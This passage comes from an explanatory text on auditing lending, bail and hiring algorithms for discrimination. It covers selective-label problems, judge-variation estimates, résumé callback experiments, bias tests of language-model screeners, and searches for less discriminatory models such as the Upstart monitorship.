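In the opening example, the lender lent to all 100 people, so an auditor could calculate false positive rates of 10% and 40%. Once the lender starts refusing flagged applicants, it will have repayment records only for the 40 people in group A and the 20 in group B to whom the model gave a 10% risk of default. A tenth of the borrowers in each group will default, so the auditor will find nothing wrong.

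Where people can override the score, outcomes are recorded for some of those flagged, but they may not be typical of everyone flagged. Suppose half of the flagged defendants in each of two groups would reoffend if released, and judges release 40 of every 100. In the first group, judges pick people with steady jobs and supportive families, which the data do not record, and 10 of the 40 reoffend. In the second, they choose no better than chance, and 20 of the 40 reoffend. The flag appears to be right 25% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, though its true accuracy is 50% in both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured this way may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

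The most cautious remedy is to consider every possible value of the missing outcomes. In the first group, anywhere from none to all of the 60 detained people might have reoffended if released, so the flag's predictive value lies between 10% and 70%, a range too wide to be very useful.

Another remedy, developed in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), is to predict the missing outcomes from the observed ones. The predictions are reliable only to the extent that refused people would have behaved like accepted people with the same recorded characteristics. In the example, this method would predict a rate of 25% for the detained members of the first group, when the true rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

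A lender could avoid this assumption by approving, at random, one in every 50 applicants whom it would normally refuse, and counting each of them 50 times in the audit. It would lose money on some of these loans. A bank can budget for that, but a court can hardly release people it considers dangerous to test a model.

### Using differences between judges

Courts sometimes produce something close to random approvals anyway. In New York City, defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different bail judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more people than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. The method has four steps:

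1. For each judge, calculate the release rate and the misconduct rate among the people released, separately for Black and White defendants.
2. Extend the pattern to a judge who releases everyone. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct rates of 28%, 30% and 32%, the rate for a judge who releases 100% should be about 34%. Because judges get similar defendants, this is also the rate for all defendants.
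3. Do the same for the share of people who commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would have released.
4. Combine these figures to get the algorithm's error rates for all defendants, including those in detention.

They estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They then trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race, and set it to release 73% of people, as the city did. Defendants it would release who would then commit misconduct made up 22.6% of all White defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. The algorithm would therefore release 65% (22.6 / 34.6) of the White defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% (21.3 / 43.6) of the Black defendants who would.

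The overall measure is a weighted average,

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,g_0 + \mu\,g_1$$

where μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, *g*<sub>1</sub> is the gap between White and Black release rates among them, and *g*<sub>0</sub> is the gap among everyone else. The result is 7.9 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10.4 points before accounting for misconduct. Most of it comes from *g*<sub>1</sub>. The gap among people who would not commit misconduct was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is little evidence that the algorithm singled out harmless Black defendants.

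Arnold and colleagues call Δ discrimination, but they calculate it from error rates, so even a calibrated score will usually produce a Δ above zero when base rates differ between groups. Their method supplies the missing outcomes but does not establish which fairness measure is right.

In this case the missing outcomes made surprisingly little difference, since using released defendants alone gives an estimate only 1.2 points lower. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports a similar result for a simpler model, which scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for selection reduced the model's prediction error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. However, New York releases most defendants, and an employer that hires one applicant in 50 is missing outcomes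 for a far larger share of people.

The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and that the trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. No judge released everyone, though some released 85% or more. If a judge releases 85% of defendants and 32% of those released commit misconduct, the rate if everyone were released would be between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of the detained 15% would have committed misconduct. Extending the trend line gives a single value within that range, but no data can confirm it.

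The method also doesn't correct label bias, because misconduct includes rearrest. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied the method to judges' decisions and attributed 4.2 points of a 6.8-point racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential. They say they take any over-policing as given. The 2024 paper's results were similar when the team counted only missed court dates as misconduct, which is somewhat reassuring.

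### Rejected borrowers and thin credit files

When lenders guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, they call it "reject inference". Blattner and Nelson had unusually good data for this in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). They linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers from 2009 to 2017 to property and bank records, so they could follow people whom a mortgage lender had turned down. More than 90% of applicants had another loan or a credit card, and Blattner and Nelson counted someone as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on one of these within two years. Among people who did get mortgages, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

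By that measure, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked minority applicants less accurately, with an AUC 7% lower than for other applicants. Its AUC was also 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for everyone else. A noisy score can be right on average and still do harm. In the earlier example, the lender gave everyone in group B the same predicted risk and so refused people who would have repaid.

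Credit-scoring models may be less accurate for minority borrowers because they have fewer of them to learn from and are not allowed to use race. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 credit-report variables. Training a separate model for each group and giving minority applicants more weight each barely narrowed the difference in accuracy. About half of the difference came from what was in the credit files, such as few accounts, a short history or past defaults. An auditor who recommends a better algorithm would therefore miss most of the problem. Some of the rest may be label bias, because not every lender reports missed payments to the credit bureaus.

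Blattner and Nelson also found a source of near-random approvals. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra borrowers show how applicants near the cut-off behave when they get a loan. Blattner and Nelson combined this evidence with a model of how lenders decide, and estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as the error in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals.

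That last figure is less certain than the difference in accuracy. It is based on the assumption that both default risk and the errors in scores follow bell curves, and it leaves out interest rates. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer race from names and addresses. But the mechanism is convincing, and it can sustain itself because someone refused a loan can't build a repayment record, so their file is still thin the next time they apply.

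## Testing with matched applications

Real applicants differ in many ways besides race and sex, so comparing their outcomes rarely shows why a gap exists. In a matched-application test, researchers avoid this problem by writing realistic applications for invented applicants, randomly assigning a name to each, and checking whether the name changes the decision. They don't need outcome labels or estimates of anyone's race, and they often don't need the deployer's permission.

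### What random names isolate

For application *i*, let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(W) be 1 if the employer would contact the applicant under a distinctively White name and 0 if it would not. Let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(B) be the same for a distinctively Black name. The average effect of the name across *n* applications is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)\right]$$

An employer sees each application under only one name, so nobody observes both terms. But if a coin toss picks the name, the two groups of applications are on average alike in every other respect, and the difference between their contact rates estimates τ.

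Suppose an employer contacts 40% of applicants with a degree and 10% of those without, and ignores names. If 60% of its White applicants and 40% of its Black applicants have degrees, it will contact 28% of the White applicants and 22% of the Black applicants. In an experiment where half the applications under each name list a degree, the contact rate will be 25% for both groups. An auditor running this experiment, like the one who queried the lender's model with invented profiles, would correctly find no disparate treatment but would not measure the six-point gap among real applicants.

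### Designing the experiment

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Their design shows the main steps:

1. Templates. The researchers chose entry-level vacancies, up to 125 per company, each in a different county. Every résumé listed a nearby high school and two or three relevant jobs with local employers.
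2. Signals. They used first names for which more than 90% of bearers belong to one race, and surnames that are similarly distinctive. This produced about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so no result depends on a single name.
3. Randomisation. Each vacancy received up to eight applications in pairs, usually a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. Chance decided which application in a pair got the Black name. The researchers also randomised sex, age and other details.
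4. Outcome. They recorded whether the company tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days.
5. Analysis. They compared applications for the same vacancy, then averaged the differences for each company.

The researchers also have to decide how many applications to send. If *p<sub>W</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the expected contact rates, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about

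$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_W(1-p_W) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_W - p_B)^2}$$

applications under each type of name. With rates of 25.1% and 23.0%, which is what the experiment found, *n* is about 6,500. A thousand applications to one company can reliably reveal only a gap of about eight points. Comparing applications for the same vacancy improves on this, but a gap of two points at a single company will usually go undetected.

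### Large differences between companies

Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, after adjustment for the other details on the résumés. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The estimated gap averaged 4.0 points among car dealers and car-service firms but about one point in banking and credit.

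The average was even more misleading for sex. Companies contacted men and women equally often overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Clothing shops contacted men about six points less often than women. An auditor who pooled the companies would have found no sex discrimination. Pooling jobs can cause the same mistake when an auditor compares selection rates.

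It is harder to say which companies discriminate. If none of the 108 did, about five would still show a gap against Black applicants at the 5% level by chance. In fact 31 did. To limit false accusations, the researchers estimated what share of a list of suspects would be innocent. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of companies with a p-value of *p* or lower, and π<sub>0</sub> the share of companies that do not discriminate. Then

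$$\text{FDR}(p) = \frac{\pi_0\, p}{F(p)}$$

is the expected share of false accusations among companies with p-values up to *p*.

The share of companies that do not discriminate, π<sub>0</sub>, is unknown, but an upper limit can be estimated from the data. Companies that do not discriminate have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while companies that discriminate have mostly small ones. From the number of large p-values, the researchers estimated that at most 39% of the 108 companies did not discriminate. Twenty-three companies had p-values of 0.0257 or lower. Using the 39% limit, the expected number of false accusations among them is 108 × 0.39 × 0.0257, or about one.

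The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which auditors of the pymetrics records used, in effect sets π<sub>0</sub> at 100%. Applied to the same p-values, it would flag only 15 companies. The less cautious method is reasonable here because its result depends little on the estimate of π<sub>0</sub>. Even with π<sub>0</sub> at 60%, the top of its uncertainty range, the method still flags 20 companies.

The experiment measures a company's whole response to an application, so it cannot separate the effect of a recruiter's choices from that of screening software. The gaps varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' hiring websites, which suggests that vendors' algorithms did not cause most of the differences between companies. The researchers doubt that such statistics alone would win a disparate-treatment case, but a regulator could use them to decide where to investigate.

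### Language models as recruiters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also screen applications, and they are much easier to test. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same application under both names and observe both *Y*(W) and *Y*(B). Only pairs with different answers matter. If the model advances only the White-named candidate in *b* pairs and only the Black-named candidate in *c* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test then calculates

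$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs, based on real US job postings, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to offer a phone interview. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names (χ² is about 186), almost the same as the average at the 108 companies.

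Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The results for the later models are convincing, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model tested from the earlier generation.

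The prompts in that experiment gave few details about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such details can greatly affect the results. The models they tested showed almost no gap when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, three leading models at the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose Black candidates for interviews at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White candidates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gaps were 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones, or women over men. Removing the references to diversity from Meta's description made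 little difference.

Salary estimates, by contrast, favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models, most of them older, estimate each candidate's salary in two recruiter roles. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. When the wording was otherwise identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of the eight cases tested. In those cases they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

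This does not contradict the callback results, since a model could advance women more often and still suggest lower pay for them. An employer that uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest pay would need to test both uses. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) simulated startup funding and found that models from five companies offered more money to female founders in all 16 test runs, though the difference was tiny in some.

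### One experiment with three formats

These studies use different models, prompts, names and applicants, so it is hard to tell which difference causes their disagreements. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, therefore varied only the format of the question. An earlier experiment on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage.

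One study used 12 nameless profiles for each domain from a public benchmark, *AgentFairBench* (2026), and tested each profile with 40 names, five for every combination of sex and four racial groups. Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. For each domain and format, the study compared results for Black, Hispanic and Asian names with those for White names, and results for women with those for men. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

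In hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). The average shortlisting rate was 56%, and the gap between the two groups was 0.2 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

A finding of no gap means little unless the experiment could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. They could reliably detect penalties only if they were at least about 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage. The largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid experiment was 0.067 positions, so they could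 have missed a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

The most obvious ranking test, in which the researchers presented one profile under four names, was uninformative because every model ranked all four candidates equally. The models also ranked candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties provide no specific evidence about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The ranking results above therefore come from groups in which the candidates' qualifications also differed, with each race appearing equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models identified only 2% of those comparisons as fairness tests.

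A candidate's place on the list affected the rankings. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. This difference is within the margin of error, so we cannot conclude from the data that list order matters more than race or sex. An employer can easily remove the effect of list order by shuffling the list several times and averaging the resulting rankings.

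Rewording the rating instruction at first seemed to produce a large bias against Black names. The cause was a mistake in how the researchers had assigned names to applications for this part of the experiment:

| Average hiring rating | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, same uneven assignment | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| New wording, uneven assignment | 3.01 | 3.43 |
| New wording, names assigned evenly | 3.23 | 3.17 |

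Black names had ended up on weaker applications, so the gap was just as large under the original wording, and it disappeared once each application carried every group's names equally often. The same problem makes real applicants hard to compare, and it can arise in any experiment that doesn't mix names and applications properly.

The paper's title overstates its findings, since neither the format nor the wording had a clear effect. But comparison with other studies supports a weaker version of the claim. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-397B advanced Black-named candidates 1.0 percentage points more often than White-named ones, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in the same model's ratings or rankings. The two studies used different questions, names and applicants, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles.

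The small number of profiles matters most for yes-or-no decisions. If a name adds two points to a score out of 100 and the cut-off is 70, it changes the result for a candidate at 69 but not for one at 40 or 90. A test can therefore miss an effect that matters in practice if it has few borderline candidates, or exaggerate it if it has too many. Auditors can reduce this problem by basing their applications on real ones, or by recording scores as well as decisions.

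### How long a result lasts

An employer that buys access to a language model does not control when the model changes. Facchini repeated the funding test on GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, using the same version name and identical prompts. Taken together, the nine effects the test measured had changed significantly. For example, an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American ones in the first year had disappeared in the second. With only 36 names, no single change was significant by the stricter analysis. Facchini also has no record of exactly which model answered in 2025.

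A year later, the other three models from the 2025 test were no longer available in the same way, and their replacements all produced different patterns. An auditor should therefore record the model version, the full prompt and the date, and repeat the test when either the version or the prompt changes. Repeating it at intervals is also worthwhile, because a model may change without a new version name.

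### What a name signals

A name can signal class as well as race. In the United States, some distinctively Black names are more common among children of less educated mothers, so an employer that passes over applicants with those names may be reacting to class, race or both. Choosing names from better-educated families does not fully solve this because, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes, people see such names as less distinctive of a racial group, which also weakens the racial signal.

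Kline and colleagues checked whether employers contacted some names less often than others of the same race and sex. If class mattered much to employers, names with different class associations should have had different contact rates. The researchers found no significant variation, which suggests that employers responded mainly to race, though the test could have missed small differences.

Language models also complicate matching because they process text in pieces called tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that names matched on their social associations can still be unequal inputs to a model. A gap between two groups of names might therefore reflect how familiar the names are to the model.

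*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with elite Chilean surnames, common ones, and rare ones that have no link to social class. All eight associated the elite surnames with high status more strongly than the rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the association. But when the models judged otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, elite surnames gave no consistent advantage over common ones. For five models, the study ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a name affects a model's decisions just because the model associates the name with a stereotype.

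### Gaps that changing a name cannot reveal

The pymetrics models had adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions, but changing the name on an application would not have revealed it, because the scores came from games. A matched test also misses adverse impact that comes from a model's use of education, work history or address, because it keeps these the same for both groups.

Auditors can also change résumé details other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. In Meta's hiring scenario, some models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, which hiding names would not have prevented.

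In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black or White name, and found no gap in approvals. They ran their main test on Google's Gemma 3 and repeated their core tests on two other open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large minority populations and paired each with a copy moved to a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open models denied the original significantly more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, 20.6 points for Hispanic areas of New York. In Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, it had favoured Black names more strongly than any other model.

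The mortgage prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, so the models did not have to infer it, and an ordinary street address might have a smaller effect. Lenders had also denied all of the original applications, so they do not represent applications in general. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's racial makeup did not consistently reduce the gaps, and sometimes increased them.

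A model can create a racial gap in funding without reacting to race. In Facchini's experiment, one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, funded founders from elite universities 33 percentage points more often than otherwise identical founders from less prestigious ones. If 30% of White founders and 10% of Black founders had attended elite universities, this preference alone would create a racial gap of almost seven points, and a test that changed only the founder's name would not reveal it. Whether the preference is justified depends on how well an elite degree predicts success, which the experiment did not measure.

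## Judging justification and searching for less discriminatory models

An auditor can help decide whether a disparity is justified by measuring how well the current model predicts and by searching for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. These two tasks correspond to the last two steps of the legal test.

### Evidence of a legitimate need

The 1978 federal guidelines on hiring accept three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job. An employer can compare people's scores with their later performance, show that the test is a sample of the work (a typing test for a typist), or show that it measures a trait the job requires. Models that score how applicants play games or rank their CVs usually need the first kind, a comparison with later performance.

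Such a study calculates the correlation between scores and performance, and the guidelines generally ask for significance at the 5% level. A large employer can meet this standard with a very weak correlation. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, although the score then accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The comparison group also matters. A model like those of pymetrics can be good at distinguishing a client's successful employees from other players without being good at telling good hires from bad ones, because the successful employees and the other players may differ in ways unrelated to the job.

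In credit, lenders usually justify a model on the grounds that it predicts default. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the lending platform, describes the common standard, under which an input or a model serves a valid need if it predicts a relevant outcome for some reason other than standing in for a protected trait. To show that the model predicts default, the lender needs repayment records from people the model was not trained on, preferably from a later period, but it rarely has such records for applicants it refused.

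### Justifying each input and threshold

A model can predict default well overall and still contain an input that contributes nothing. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that is not allowed to penalise divorced applicants but uses two other inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Both inputs predict default, but their predictive power falls to zero when a statistician adds marital status to the model, so they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan argues that a lender should remove a proxy if the model is just as accurate without it.

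An auditor can test whether an input improves a model's accuracy by retraining the model without it. Testing related inputs together is safer because two inputs may carry the same information. If they do, accuracy falls only when the auditor removes both.

Inputs that improve prediction only slightly are harder to judge. According to Relman Colfax, the US regulator of the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has warned that an input may be unlawful if it adds to a disparity and improves prediction "only marginally". National Law Review reports that Massachusetts regulators alleged that a student lender's models used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this led to worse results for some racial groups. The lender settled. To justify using the college's default rate, a lender would have to show that it improves predictions in a model that already includes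 the applicant's own income and debts.

Accuracy does not justify a threshold either. Suppose a lender earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on each default. A loan to someone with default risk *p* breaks even when

$$300\,(1-p) = 3000\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{300}{3300} \approx 9.1\%$$

If the lender refuses everyone above 5%, it turns away people who would be profitable on average. It may have a good reason, such as limited capital, but the model's accuracy doesn't justify the cutoff. The same applies to an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants when those in the next tenth do the job equally well.

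### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in each group would repay. Two models each refuse all 40 people who would default and wrongly refuse 40 who would repay. The first makes 10 of those mistakes in group A and 30 in group B, so it approves 70 people from A and 50 from B, an impact ratio of 0.71. The second makes 20 in each group and approves 60 from each. Both models are right about 80% of applicants, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

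Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because inputs overlap, so different combinations predict about equally well. It also arises because training usually involves chance, for example in which records the developer sets aside for testing. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained standard models thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five. But they trained on samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, so their retrained models would probably differ less.

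A deployer might reply that a gap is unavoidable if the groups really do repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when that is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

$$U = a - \lambda d$$

where *a* is the share of good borrowers it approves, *d* is the share of defaulters it approves, and λ is the weight the lender puts on avoiding defaulters. Let group 1 be the one that repays more often. The groups have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> members and repayment rates *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, and in total *n*<sub>+</sub> people repay and *n*<sub>−</sub> default. A set of decisions with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current model's *U* is no higher than

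$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\; \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right)(b_1 - b_2)$$

For the 100 borrowers in the opening example, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − (50/70) × 0.2 = 0.86. The lender's model approves 54 of the 70 who repay and 6 of the 30 who default, so its *U* is 0.57, below the limit. Differing repayment rates therefore do not force this lender to accept a gap. But removing the gap may require knowing in advance who will repay, and this lender's model can sort people into only two levels of risk. The theorem shows that a gap is not mathematically inevitable, but it does not show that the lender could have built a better model.

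### How much performance an alternative may lose

In practice, the model with the smaller gap often predicts slightly less accurately. Suppose a lender receives 8,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B, and its loans have the same profits and losses as before.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 4,800 (60%) | 4,720 (59%) |
| Approved, group B | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
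| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 5.0% | 5.05% |
| Defaults | 282 | 287 |
| Profit | $761,400 | $756,900 |

The alternative approves 120 more people from group B and 80 fewer from group A. It leads to five more defaults and lowers the lender's profit by 0.6%. Whether the current model is justified depends on how much loss of performance the lender tolerates. It is justified if the lender tolerates none, or if the default rate may rise by only 0.5% of its present value, to 5.025%. If the rate may rise by 5% of its present value, to 5.25%, the alternative is good enough and the current model is hard to defend.

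Courts and agencies have not set a numerical threshold for how closely an alternative must match the original in performance or cost. Some courts require it to be "equally effective", though one court read this as "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical". The hiring guidelines use the standard "substantially equally valid". As Hays and colleagues point out, the US housing department wrote in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it wrote that some extra cost does not rule one out.

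Some lenders set their own limit on how much predictive performance they will give up to reduce a disparity. Relman Colfax gives the example of a 5% drop in KS, which would let a model with a KS of 40 fall to 38. KS is a common measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers. It is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups that score below the cut-off. Some lenders use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance, because a lender that ignores a 5% drop as a model ages can hardly call the same drop unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a disparity.

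All these standards test whether the alternative is good enough for the business, without directly testing whether the reduction in disparity outweighs its drawbacks. Consumer-protection law does require weighing harm against benefit to decide whether a practice is "unfair", as Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic UDAP*. But regulators' use of that law against discrimination is contested, and in 2023 a federal court struck down the CFPB's attempt to include this use in its examination manual.

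### Ways to search

The simplest way to look for a less discriminatory model is to drop or change inputs. For example, a lender can cap the length of a credit history at ten years so that the model cannot distinguish a customer with 20 years of history from one with 40, a difference that would reveal a good deal about age. With dozens of inputs there are too many combinations to try by hand, so a program searches for those that narrow the gap between groups while keeping most of the model's accuracy.

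Another method is to retrain the model many times with different random settings or data samples, discard the versions that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest gap. Developers can also vary training settings, such as the limit on the model's complexity.

A more direct method adds a fairness term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\left|s_A - s_B\right|$$

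Here *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the two groups' selection rates. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and raising λ narrows the gap but reduces accuracy. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model checks the first model's output for disparities, and training adjusts the first model to reduce them.

The lender can also keep the same model and change the approval threshold. Accepting a higher level of risk for everyone often narrows the gap in approval rates between groups, but also leads to more defaults. Setting a separate threshold for each group can remove the gap.

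Separate limits raise the clearest disparate-treatment objection because they use race in each decision. A fairness term is more disputed because it uses race in training but not in the finished model. Legal scholars whom Fagan cites disagree about whether this needs the same justification as affirmative action. Choosing among models that were all trained without race is easier to defend, though someone still has to look at racial outcomes to choose. Dropping an input that adds no accuracy is safest because the lender can justify it without mentioning race.

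The objection is probably stronger now for credit cards and other loans outside the Fair Housing Act. Before the CFPB removed the effects test, its examiners told some card lenders to look for less discriminatory models after finding worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. A lender that looks for such models today can no longer say that the federal credit regulation requires the search, although it may be able to cite state law.

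### The Upstart monitorship

The best public record of such a search comes from Upstart, whose model uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to price consumer loans for partner banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Their agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) directed the monitor to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness, but did not define "maintain".

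Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one racial group makes up at least 80% of students have the same average as the rest. The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex, but its method could not detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs.

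The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the monitor's trigger for a search. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and training settings and focused on two of the resulting models:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approvals for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with a ratio of at least 0.90 |
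| Increase in prediction error, in points on Upstart's confidential scale | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

To decide how much loss of accuracy was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the error of Upstart's own model varied between test samples. The standard error of the average was 10 points, so the monitor treated any alternative whose average error was within 10 points of that model's as accurate enough. Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not. With the larger number of samples Upstart usually uses, the limit would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would have barely passed.

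The monitor also trained a simpler pair of models on older loans and tested them on loans from early 2019. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the other on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. This suggests that small differences in accuracy may not last. However, the monitor had chosen the less discriminatory model's inputs using data that included the later loans, which may have helped that model.

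Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. It instead recommended its method for future versions, but the parties could not agree on how much extra error to tolerate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the disagreement, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the current model's error on five test samples is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's is exactly 5 points higher on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because 5 points is less than the standard error of the current model's average, which is about 7 points. Upstart would compare the models sample by sample, find the alternative worse every time, and reject it.

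Upstart's statistical argument is stronger. Both models are tested on the same easy and hard samples, so variation between samples does not show that the models are equally good. Oddly, the monitor's limit also shrinks as the lender tests on more data, even if the cost of an error stays the same.

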